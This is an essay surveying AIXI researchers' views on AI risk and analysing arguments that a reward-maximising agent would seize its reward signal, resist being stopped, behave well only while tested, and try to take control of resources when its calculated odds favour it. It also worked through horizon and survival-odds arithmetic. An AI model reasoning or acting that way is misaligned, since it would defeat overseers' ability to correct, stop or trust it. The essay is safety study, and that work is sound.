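Legg ended his 2008 thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea, a subject he described as almost taboo among researchers. He argued, without relying on a forecast, that the human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent machine possible. It runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much, and wires on a chip carried signals 4 million times as fast as nerve fibres do. Legg considered several ways to build a more intelligent machine,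 including scaling down AIXI, simulating the brain and artificial evolution, and found none that was certain to fail. He thought even a small chance of such a machine justified preparing early, because moral debate moves more slowly than technology. People argued about racial equality for centuries, for example, and some still don't accept it.

Legg thought machine intelligence could bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", and gave no odds. He praised the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem, and hoped his introduction to AIXI would encourage more people to use the theory to study safety. But on his last page he wrote that power is neither good nor evil in itself, because "power amplifies intention". This differs in emphasis from Yudkowsky's argument, in which power amplifies the machine's intention rather than its makers'.

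Legg first put numbers on the danger in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, in reply to Alexander Kruel, a blogger who called himself XiXiDu. Kruel was emailing AI researchers questions about risk to find out how academics saw the subject, as he explained in the email that Gyrodiot (2020) reprinted in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He asked Legg for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reproduces part of the answer. Legg said that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that dying out within a year of human-level AI was very different from dying out within a million years. He put the probability of the first at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

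The range assumes the AI is badly done. If Legg had thought there was a 50% chance of that, and no danger otherwise, his overall estimate would have been 2.5% to 25%.

Legg told Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. He expected human engineers, not the machine itself, to take the first step beyond human level. After that, he thought self-improvement could be very fast or turn out to be impossible.

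Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody can make something safe without knowing how it will work. One reader replied that researchers could study a family of designs and build from it only after checking that the family was safe. Legg thought too few people were aware of the danger, but he also feared that once more people were, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

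His forecast of when human-level AI will arrive has hardly changed. In 2011 he gave it a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In a December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, summarised by The Decoder, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. He also said on the podcast that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit. He still held the 2028 forecast in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He disagreed with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had both announced that AGI was already here.

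Legg has kept 2028 as his 50% date for 15 years, which amounts to a large change of mind. A smooth curve fitted to his 2011 answers puts about 43% of the probability before 2026 and only about 7% between 2026 and 2028. Someone who held that view and had since learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by 2026 would now give it about a 13% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg gives it 50%. Either what he has seen since 2011 has made him far more confident about the next two years, or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than what he had in mind then.

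In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) suggested that the best way to make such a system safe might be to "do the obvious thing", and invited the audience to tell him afterwards why this was a terrible idea. He wanted an AGI to be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He proposed that the AI reason explicitly about whether an action is right before taking it, using what psychologists call "System 2", or slow, deliberate thinking. This ethical reasoning would have to control the choice of action, which in AIXI depends only on reward.

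In April 2025 Legg and his colleagues at DeepMind published a 145-page paper on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that they warned of "severe harm" from AGI without explaining how AGI might cause extinction. The paper covers deliberate misuse, AI that acts against its developers' intentions, accidents, and harm from many interacting systems where no single system is at fault. Legg told Axios that the technology "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025).

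By September 2026 Legg was also willing to discuss slowing down. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for companies to slow their releases of the most advanced models without pausing, and Legg called this "worth considering". The new institute's three directors, including Legg, listed a possible loss of control over self-improving systems among their concerns.

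### Jürgen Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber answered the same questions more briefly. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), he was asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe people out and replied, "Low for the next few months." He thought there was a high chance that, over the next few decades, a human-level AI could make itself vastly superhuman within hours or days. His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed "almost there".

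One of his examples was the Gödel machine, a program design he had published in 2003. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The proof must account for the machine's limited computing power. This limit gives the machine a reason to improve itself that AIXI lacks, because AIXI has unlimited computation.

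Schmidhuber thought that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expected that once someone publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, many people will use it and give their machines many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources, he argued, will then determine which goals help a machine multiply. He thought the survivors will define which values are good, "since only survivors promote their values".

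This is close to Hutter's picture of competing agents. One reader agreed with the prediction and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. Another pointed out that a machine able to become vastly superhuman within hours might take over before it had any competitors. Schmidhuber could reply that even a very fast machine needs time to gain power in the physical world. His remark about survivors is weaker, because it is only a prediction about which values will be common. A plague that killed everyone would also survive us, but we wouldn't call its effects good.

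He expects most advanced AIs to leave people behind. In a talk transcribed on organism.earth, he imagines someone in the distant future looking back on the brief period in which biology turned into AI. By then, AIs with their own goals have spread into space, and almost all intelligence is artificial. In later interviews he has dismissed the fear of a conflict between AI and humans. He argues that superintelligent AI scientists would want to protect life because they came from it and would be fascinated by it, and that they would find one another and the resources of space more interesting than humans.

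Curiosity may not be safe, though. Eray Özkural, a computer scientist whom Kruel also interviewed, pointed out that an agent built to learn as much as possible might take over the solar system to get more computing power. A machine interested in where life came from could satisfy that interest with records and a few specimens. And by Schmidhuber's own argument about survivors, a machine's interest in protecting people will last only if it helps the machine compete.

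He objects to slowing AI down mostly because he thinks it can't be done. "You cannot stop it," he said in May 2023, as quoted in Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?*, arguing that countries with different goals will not join a moratorium. In another interview he noted that people who used new weapons, from sticks to drones, soon faced the same weapons in their opponents' hands. That comparison is somewhat reassuring about people who use AI against other people, but less so about an AI with its own goals, since people would need other AIs they could trust to oppose it. In June 2023 he told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that there were limits to how far anyone could guarantee that advanced machines would keep human values, though he was cautiously optimistic.

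Schmidhuber returned to the subject in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (September 2026), when several AI companies were talking about machines that improve themselves. He traces the idea to his 1987 diploma thesis, written when computing cost about 100 million times as much as it does today. Self-improving software is now practical, he writes, but full self-improvement also requires hardware that improves itself in the physical world. If he is right, machines will depend on factories run by people for some time after they can rewrite their own code.

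In the systems the note describes, a program modifies itself, and a surrounding procedure keeps only the "useful" modifications. In his method from the 1990s, a change was useful if it increased the reward the program collected per unit of time. Anything that reward doesn't measure, including harm to people, has no effect on which changes survive.

### Laurent Orseau and Tom Everitt

Orseau, who had proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early, also took part in Kruel's series. He gave a 50% chance of AI as good as humans at science and engineering by 2032, and 90% by 2100. He doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. He argued that if the software of the human mind were easy to improve, natural selection would probably have improved it already, and that faster hardware brings only gradual gains. This argument isn't conclusive, because evolution could make only small, immediately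 useful changes, while an engineer can redesign a whole system. Despite his doubts, Orseau thought people should prepare for a faster rise "just in case".

Orseau worried more about power than about intelligence. An AI no cleverer than a person could copy itself, restore itself from backups, move between computers at the speed of light and send emails in anyone's name. It would be very hard to imprison or destroy, so it could pursue its goals at little risk to itself. To illustrate how power affects morality, he imagined a repulsive stranger following someone for hours through a lonely wood. The person being followed has a box with a button that makes anything vanish without pain or trace. Orseau suspected that many people who would never shoot the stranger would be tempted to press the button.

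Like Schmidhuber, he had no hope of a complete guarantee. "A provably friendly AI is a dead AI," he said, partly because bad people would want to use any AI that worked. He thought it might be possible, under some constraints, to prove that the chance of unfriendly behaviour is very small. Leo Pape, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, did not think even that was possible. He told Kruel that proof was for mathematics and not for real machines, and that people greatly overestimated the risk, since human-level AI was at least several hundred years away.

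When Kruel asked Orseau for a probability of extinction, Orseau gave no number but said the risk would be "pretty low, as long as we take them into account seriously". He expected that a working system below human level would make most researchers think hard about the consequences, and that an AI would usually prefer a compromise to a dangerous fight with humanity. The second point holds only while people can still hurt the machine, which his own remarks about backups and copies put in doubt.

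Orseau and Everitt both later joined DeepMind, where Orseau worked on agents that don't learn to resist interruption. Everitt's doctoral thesis under Hutter, finished in 2018, was about making AGI safe. He has since used causal diagrams to work out whether a training method gives an agent a reason to influence its own reward. His method treats misalignment as something a designer can find and remove before building the machine, provided the diagram includes every route by which the agent could affect its reward.

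### Jan Leike and Michael Cohen

In 2017, Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg created a set of small grid-based games that test whether a learning agent behaves safely, for example when nobody is watching. Leike had finished his doctorate under Hutter the year before, having proved that a bad prior can make AIXI do almost anything. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment work. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading a new team there that aimed to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic to lead similar work.

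He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%, a wider range than Legg's, but he has also explained why he is hopeful about alignment research. People often find it easier to judge work than to produce it, so they may be able to supervise machines that do the work better than they can. They also don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They could first align a system just good enough to do alignment research, then use it to help align the next one. The plan depends on people being able to recognise bad safety research, including research that a machine has produced to mislead them.

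Cohen is the most alarmed of Hutter's former students. In 2022 he, Hutter and Michael Osborne published an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its own reward, with catastrophic results. Cohen and Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023, where Cohen said that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk because "it could kill everyone".

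Cohen doesn't think testing can solve the problem. In 2024 he and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in the journal *Science* that a capable agent that plans far ahead might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. A test that let the agent do real harm would itself be dangerous. They concluded that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. The proposal doesn't cover other kinds of AI, so it is narrower than a general halt.

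In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, in which hundreds of researchers and executives called extinction from AI a risk to treat as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI quotes the statement at the start of its own case, but a person can sign it while thinking extinction unlikely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding statement, whose signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Legg's interest in slower releases falls well short of such a ban.

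### What they disagree about

The developers disagree very little about AIXI itself. They share a definition and a set of theorems, and none of their positions requires any of those theorems to be false. Cohen's argument is consistent with Leike's work on bad priors because Cohen states the assumptions it needs.

They differ more about which real machines matter. Cohen warns about agents that plan over long periods to get reward, which are the real machines most like AIXI. Leike has spent most of the past few years on language models. Schmidhuber thinks the important thing is a whole population of self-improving machines, so the properties of any one design have little effect on the outcome. Legg's recent concerns include misuse and accidents, which could happen with machines that have no goals.

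They also disagree about what people can do. Leike and Everitt treat alignment as a research problem that may well have a solution, and Cohen wants the law to prevent certain machines from being built until one is found. Schmidhuber would remain pessimistic even if Legg's ethical AGI worked perfectly, because someone else could build a machine without the ethics. Only rules that bind everyone, or friendly machines strong enough to restrain the others, would solve this problem, and he doesn't believe that countries will agree on rules.

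Finally, these researchers disagree about what would count as a disaster. Legg, Leike and Cohen assume that losing humanity would be one. Schmidhuber hopes that people will be safe, but he also describes a universe in which almost all intelligence is artificial as the next stage of a long history, and calls himself a tiny piece of the puzzle. Yudkowsky could accept Schmidhuber's prediction that machines with their own goals will spread through space and still see it as the catastrophe he wants to prevent, so no theorem about AIXI could settle their disagreement.

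## Would such an agent seize its reward and resist being stopped?

Cohen's warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone depends on an argument about agents that maximise reward. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent maximises the reward signal, not what its makers meant the signal to stand for.
2. It can form the hypothesis that the signal is open to control, and test it.
3. It is able to take control of the signal.
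4. Keeping control requires resources and the removal of anything that might interfere.
5. People lose the contest that follows.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to imply reward tampering. If premise 4 were false, an agent could tamper with its reward and then do little further harm. The developers disagree mostly about premise 4.

### An agent that can write its own inputs

Premise 1 is true of AIXI by definition, because its equation adds up reward inputs and gives value to nothing else. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when such an agent can edit its own inputs. Mark Ring, who worked at IDSIA, and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can give it any program, including one that replaces some or all of the observations. The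 box represents any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but value different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Total reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | The chance of soon observing that it has met its goal | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
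| Prediction seeker | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | How much it learns about its world | Makes no lasting use of it |

The knowledge seeker is the exception because it already knows whatever it would tell the box to show. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that rewards "can easily be faked" but new knowledge can't. He admitted that the 2011 version of the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at an untuned television forever. He, Lattimore and Hutter were then finishing a version without this fault.

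The reward seeker doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward per step for honest work in a world with a box. Using the box earns at least p on average, because the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone earns at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes a reward of 1 in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once p is above 1/(2 − r). The agent switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5, and by 91% if honest work earns 0.9.

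The goal seeker may need much less evidence. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes five steps and faking it takes one, the agent uses the box once p is above 1/16.

Ring and Orseau argued for these results but did not prove them, and they assumed that the agent had already explored enough to suspect that the box existed.

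The best objection to premise 1 is that designers could build a different kind of agent. In reply to the delusion box, Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes an agent that values states of the world as its own model describes them, much as people care about their health and relationships. Such an agent would gain nothing by faking its inputs, provided its model is accurate. Hibbard thought an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. His proposal gives designers a reason not to build a pure reward maximiser, but it doesn't make a pure reward maximiser any safer.

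### Two explanations for the same rewards

Ring and Orseau's agents already suspected that the delusion box would let them control the reward they observed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would look for evidence of whether it could control its reward.

Cohen and Hutter explained the main example in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 reporting how good the world is. A camera shows this number to the agent, which acts to maximise it. So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent therefore has two models of where its reward comes from. In the box model, future rewards will match the display, so the agent can get more reward only by improving the world. In the camera model, they will match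 whatever is in front of the camera.

The agent can find out which model is right by putting a piece of paper between the camera and the box. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The box model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera. It then drops the box model and tries to control what the camera records.

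Even an agent that strongly favours the box model may find this test worthwhile. Suppose it gives the camera model a probability of only 1%, earns a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, and loses one step's reward by running the test. If the camera model is right, the agent can earn 1 per step afterwards, a gain of 0.4. With a horizon of h steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × (h − 1), which exceeds the 0.6 lost when h is above 151. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead therefore runs the test, while one that looks ten steps ahead doesn't.

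The operators can't correct the agent by sending different rewards. If they catch it with the paper and make the box show 0 for an hour, the camera model still fits, because the camera saw a 0. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent may decide that people were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

Several critics objected to premise 1 on different grounds, arguing that an agent trained with reward might not be trying to maximise it. One compared such an agent to a monk who believes that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess what produces reward in each new game and test its guesses. He expects an agent with this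 skill to use it elsewhere too.

His answer shows that a very capable agent must be able to track where reward comes from, but not that it would put reward above everything else outside the games. AIXI's equation rules out the monk's choice, so the objection matters only for trained systems, and even there it may not remove the danger. Quintin Pope, another critic, remarked that an agent with other goals would probably also want to control the reward button, to stop people from using it to change those goals.

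### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues relied on six assumptions. Most of the exceptions in the right-hand column are ones that Cohen has discussed himself.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do | It earns its reward without considering where the reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Its design makes it avoid anything unfamiliar |
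| It has no large initial bias against the camera model | It has only ever seen chessboards |
| A test that separates the two models costs little | It counts rewards only a few steps ahead |
| A feat is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action if no conceivable theoretical argument rules it out | A sealed room shuts in both the agent and its operator |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | It is only slightly more capable than its opponents |

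The chessboard case shows how much the agent's prior matters. A program for a world that consists of a chessboard is much shorter than one for a planet with a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell, so an agent that has seen only chess would strongly favour the first program. If the camera model needed 20 more bits than the box model, the test in the example above would be worthwhile only with a horizon of about 1.6 million steps, instead of 151. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to work in the real world. They would already need a detailed model of it, so a camera or a memory cell would take few extra bits to describe.

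The fifth assumption supports premise 3, that the agent is able to take control. It is weak on its own, because for most difficult feats we have neither a method nor a proof that no method exists. But the agent needs to find only one route to its reward among very many, through its hardware, its software or the people who look after it. Cohen thinks anyone who says no easy route exists has to show why.

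Premise 5 says that people would lose. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists several ways to resist arguments that AI will seize power, including doubting that anyone can build a system powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Cohen's argument sets no date, and it covers only agents that could take over the world if they tried. He makes no claim about agents merely as clever as Einstein. This restriction makes premise 5 true almost by definition, but leaves open whether anyone will ever build such an agent.

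Cohen later estimated the chance that they will, and that it will end in catastrophe. He assumed that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and deliberately tilted his figures towards optimism: a 20% chance that governments successfully ban dangerous agents, 28% that some smaller group stops everyone from deploying them, 3% that practically nobody is careless enough to run one, and 10% that careless builders always happen to break one of his six assumptions. Adding these as if no two could overlap gives humanity at most a 61% chance of survival. The figures are personal guesses, and most concern politics, which the theory of AIXI doesn't cover.

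### Hutter's change of position

Hutter departed from his earlier remarks when he signed this argument. In 2005 he had expected AIXI to avoid tampering with its reward, as most people avoid hard drugs. At a conference in 2010, he said he could prove this in some cases but not in all. Many others also expected such machines to choose not to tamper, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 and concluded that the problem remained unsolved.

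Ring and Orseau had already pointed out a weakness in the comparison with drugs. A human addict loses judgement and neglects the outside world, whereas the reward seeker fakes only one number, its reward, and can still reason and observe everything else. Their goal seeker and prediction seeker are more like addicts, because they have to replace what they observe and so can no longer see the outside world.

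By 2020 Hutter had accepted that AIXI would tamper with its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Cohen and Badri Vellambi, explains that AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" prevents it from being made to solve arbitrary tasks. Two years later, in the article that The Decoder republished, he and Cohen wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reward learner would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity* quotes Cohen as saying that catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely" under the conditions they had identified.

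This is close to the statement that Yudkowsky attributed to Hutter in 2012, which Hutter denied making. It doesn't quite contradict Hutter's remark at the time that these were open questions, because the 2022 conclusion depends on assumptions that may be false. But his reasoning had changed. In 2005 he thought the agent's interest in survival would keep it from tampering, whereas according to the argument he signed in 2022, that interest makes a tampering agent dangerous.

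He still didn't regard that last step as proven. In his 2024 keynote he conjectured that an agent that had taken over its reward would go on preserving itself, including by gathering power and resources, and he invited ambitious doctoral students to prove or disprove this. The 2022 article had presented much the same claim as a consequence of its assumptions.

### Holding the button or guarding it

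One reader could see how the 2022 argument led to tampering, but not how it led to catastrophe without further assumptions. An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step might have nothing left to do.

People who discussed AIXI on the forum LessWrong considered three things it might do after seizing its reward button: keep pressing it until the electricity ran out, fly off to somewhere with plenty of sunlight, or kill everyone who might switch it off. One of them expected AIXI simply to keep pressing. He argued that AIXI doesn't know that the machine running it is itself, so it wouldn't expect unplugging the machine to end its rewards. A listener to Hutter's keynote had a similar hope, that a tampering agent might reduce itself to a feedback loop that gives endless reward with no thought and hardly any power, which would amount to suicide.

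Orseau's answers support the opposite view. He told Muehlhauser that even an agent modelled as standing outside its world can predict that something will "kill" it, in a sense. If an anvil falls on a robot's body, the robot can no longer act or receive reward. The body is part of the environment the robot learns about, so the robot can foresee and avoid this. AIXI could therefore have a reason to protect its sensors and the cable that carries its reward. Damage to the computer that chooses its actions is a harder case, because the theory places that computer outside the world. Orseau has also written that once nobody can threaten such an agent or force it to cooperate, it will pursue its own goal and regard people only as tools.

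The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper supports him. It considers an agent whose program the world can read and rewrite, so the agent can die. In the simplest case, the program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. While the agent is intact, it uses the delusion box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its program is intact, so Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible reward seeker behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Their argument assumes that the agent already knows its environment, but they expect an agent that has to learn to end up behaving the same way.

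They saw two likely outcomes for the goal seeker. It may look for a safe state and then use the box for as long as it needs to, or it may pursue its goal in the real world without the box. It may prefer the box if the real goal is dangerous to pursue. It could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, whichever works best, so an agent that wants to survive doesn't have to attack anyone.

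Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would compete with us for "every joule of usable energy on Earth" to build a fortress around its camera, against asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". Once its reward is at the maximum, it can raise the total only by running for longer, and small reductions in risk can add a lot of time. A machine with a 0.99 chance of surviving each year can expect to run for about 100 years. At 0.999 this rises to 1,000 years, and at 0.9999 to 10,000. The agent has no other use for its resources, so it would use them for any guard or spare part that reduces the yearly risk even slightly.

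The same arithmetic is evidence against the hope that the agent would reduce itself to a feedback loop. Even a loop that needs very little power stops if something destroys it, so an agent that compared entering the loop immediately with protecting it first would protect it first.

But removing people could be risky for the agent. If it relies on them to run the power stations, killing them would shorten its own life, and a failed attempt to take control might lead to its destruction. For this reason, Orseau thought an AI would usually prefer a compromise to a fight. That depends on its chance of winning and on how much future reward is at stake. Suppose the agent can expect 100 years of reward if it leaves people alone, 1,000 if it takes control, and none if it tries and fails. An agent that counts all future reward equally will try if its chance of success is above 10%. It may cooperate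 for a long time until its chances are that good.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Changing the agent's horizon can reverse this decision. In the table below, an agent that leaves people alone has a 99% chance of surviving each year. An agent that tries to take control has a 10% chance of being destroyed immediately, but if it survives the attempt, its chance of surviving each year rises to 99.9%. The table shows the expected years of full reward within the horizon, counting the year in which the agent fails as a full year.

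| Horizon | Leave people alone | Try to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 9.56 | 8.96 |
| 100 years | 63.4 | 85.7 |
| 1,000 years | 100 | 569 |
| No limit | 100 | 900 |

With these numbers, trying to take control becomes the better choice at a horizon of 25 years. At shorter horizons, the agent would lose more from a possible defeat than it could gain from extra security, because most of the benefit of that security would come after its horizon ends.

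A constant discount has a similar effect. With a factor of 0.99 per year, the discounted total is about 50 for a yearly survival chance of 0.99, 91 for 0.999 and 99 for 0.9999. Perfect safety would raise the total to only 100. The agent still prefers more safety to less, but beyond some point even a small loss or risk outweighs what it could gain.

An extreme case is the version of AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered Hutter proposing, which would discount future rewards so steeply that it looked only about five seconds ahead. If the risk of being stopped is 1% per year, the chance of it happening in the next five seconds is roughly one in 600 million, so the agent has almost no reason to build defences. It would still resist someone already reaching for the plug if it could stop them in time.

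A short horizon also makes the agent less likely to discover that it can tamper, because the test with the piece of paper may lose more reward than the agent could regain within that horizon. Cohen considers a short horizon one of the most straightforward ways to avoid his argument's conclusion. He doesn't expect developers to choose it without a good reason, since many people and companies will want agents that plan over the long term.

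## Does a theory of an agent outside its world apply to machines inside it?

An agent has a reason to defend itself only if it can foresee that someone might stop it. AIXI can foresee damage to its camera or its reward cable, but the theory places the computer that calculates its actions outside the world. A real machine's computer is inside the world, so it is unclear how many of the conclusions about AIXI apply to real machines.

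Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* uses two characters to contrast dualistic agents, such as AIXI, with embedded agents. Alexei, the dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. Nothing in the game can change his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives in the real world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and events in it can change how she thinks.

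### No hypothesis contains AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they specify an action's results but not what produces the action. The planning formula instead assumes that AIXI will take the best action at every later step. Evidence can't change this assumption, because the assumption is part of the formula, not of any hypothesis.

A hypothesis can't contain an exact copy of AIXI either, since every hypothesis is computable and AIXI isn't. AIXItl is computable, but it takes far longer to choose each action than it allows its programs, so it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses. A program could contain a good approximation of either agent. AIXI might then learn a great deal about a machine in its environment that behaves much like AIXI, while still assuming that its own actions come from somewhere else.

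### The anvil

*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. He argued that they can't represent an outside event changing their own computations.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot whose computer sits in a metal box. One wire brings in the camera picture and the reward, and another carries commands to the arms. AIXI has learned an accurate model of physics. If an anvil lands on the camera, the model correctly predicts a black picture. If it lands on the box, the model predicts crushed metal, but also that commands will keep appearing on the outgoing wire, because the model still receives an action at every step. A commenter on Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* gave the example of a laser that slices the machine in half. In the model's simulation, the cut separates the two wires, and the outgoing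 one still carries AIXI's choices.

AIXI can nevertheless represent the practical result. A program that gives zero reward forever once the box is crushed is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses. What matters is how probable AIXI considers it. Let p be the probability that crushing the box ends all reward, and q the probability that it raises the reward to 1 per step for good. Otherwise the reward stays at its present level, r. Dropping the anvil then has the higher expected reward if

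q > p × r / (1 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step drops the anvil if it thinks a gain is more likely than ruin. An agent that earns 0.9 drops it only if it thinks a gain is more than nine times as likely as ruin. So AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil out of curiosity alone, and it could leave the anvil alone without being sure that dropping it is fatal. But AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee that it will judge these probabilities sensibly.

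### Whether experience could teach it

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes that a trainer lower the robot's reward slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil or goes near a volcano. She argues that after eight lessons like these, a Solomonoff predictor should recognise a ninth danger. Bensinger replies that the robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which doesn't help with dangers they have overlooked. He adds that small punishments near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. The robot can also see that punishments come only when the trainer's hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to test what happens when the trainer has left.

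Xia also suggests harmless damage, such as sticking a magnet on a fuse so the robot sees its right arm slow down. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could learn a detailed model of its hardware this way, but he doubts that this would be enough, because AIXI would still assume that its future actions will follow from intact memories.

His other argument is about simplicity. Every run of zeros in AIXI's past has ended, so a program in which this anvil brings zeros forever needs extra bits to describe the exception. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, and asks how likely that person should think it that the next attempt will end the universe. (Later work gives AIXI something closer to a concept of death, by treating the probability missing from Solomonoff's prior as the chance that its inputs will stop.)

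The argument about simplicity shows that p is small, but q is small too, since a program in which a crushed box brings lasting bliss also needs an exception. If the exception for ruin takes 10 extra bits and the one for bliss takes 12, ruin is four times as likely, and an agent that earns 0.5 leaves the anvil alone. A few warnings from a trainer could widen the difference. Bensinger's argument therefore gives no reason to expect AIXI to destroy itself, though it shows that AIXI's safety would depend on details of its prior and training.

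Some of Bensinger's readers thought that experience would be enough. One pointed out that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his children if he hadn't watched them. Another imagined several AIXItl robots that can read one another's observations and rewards. If someone crushed one with an anvil, the others would read garbage from it and might infer that anvils would do the same to them. A third replied that the survivors' own inputs would continue, so the death of a twin would be just another observation. Bensinger conceded that if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually arrive at one, his criticism would be "very wrong".

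Hutter has long maintained in conversation that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. Part of the disagreement came from a detail that AIXI's definition leaves open. Suppose engineers use an electrode to make the computer send "left" when AIXI's calculation gave "right". On the usual reading, AIXI treats "left" as its own past choice. *Anvil Problem* mentions that redefining how AIXI treats such an override might solve the problem in practice.

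The redefined agent works out what it would have chosen at each past step and compares that with what its camera shows the robot doing. It can learn that tampering with the box makes the robot disobey, and so predict that crushing the box would make the robot disobey permanently. This gives it a reason to protect the box, though it never concludes that the box does its thinking. The remedy requires someone to tamper with the box harmlessly first, and a real machine could only approximate the calculation.

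### When the agent's own code matters

Soares showed that dualism can make an agent lose reward even when it is in no danger of being destroyed. In one of his games, a robot with cargo worth $1 meets another agent with cargo worth $100. The other agent will trade only if it inspects the robot's memory and finds a simple program there that is certain to drop the cargo. AIXItl controls its output but not the rest of its memory, so it can never install the program, however long it trains.

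A reader responded by proposing a design in which AIXItl outputs a program, which the robot runs before restoring AIXItl from a backup. The reader admitted that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and still wouldn't understand that it might die.

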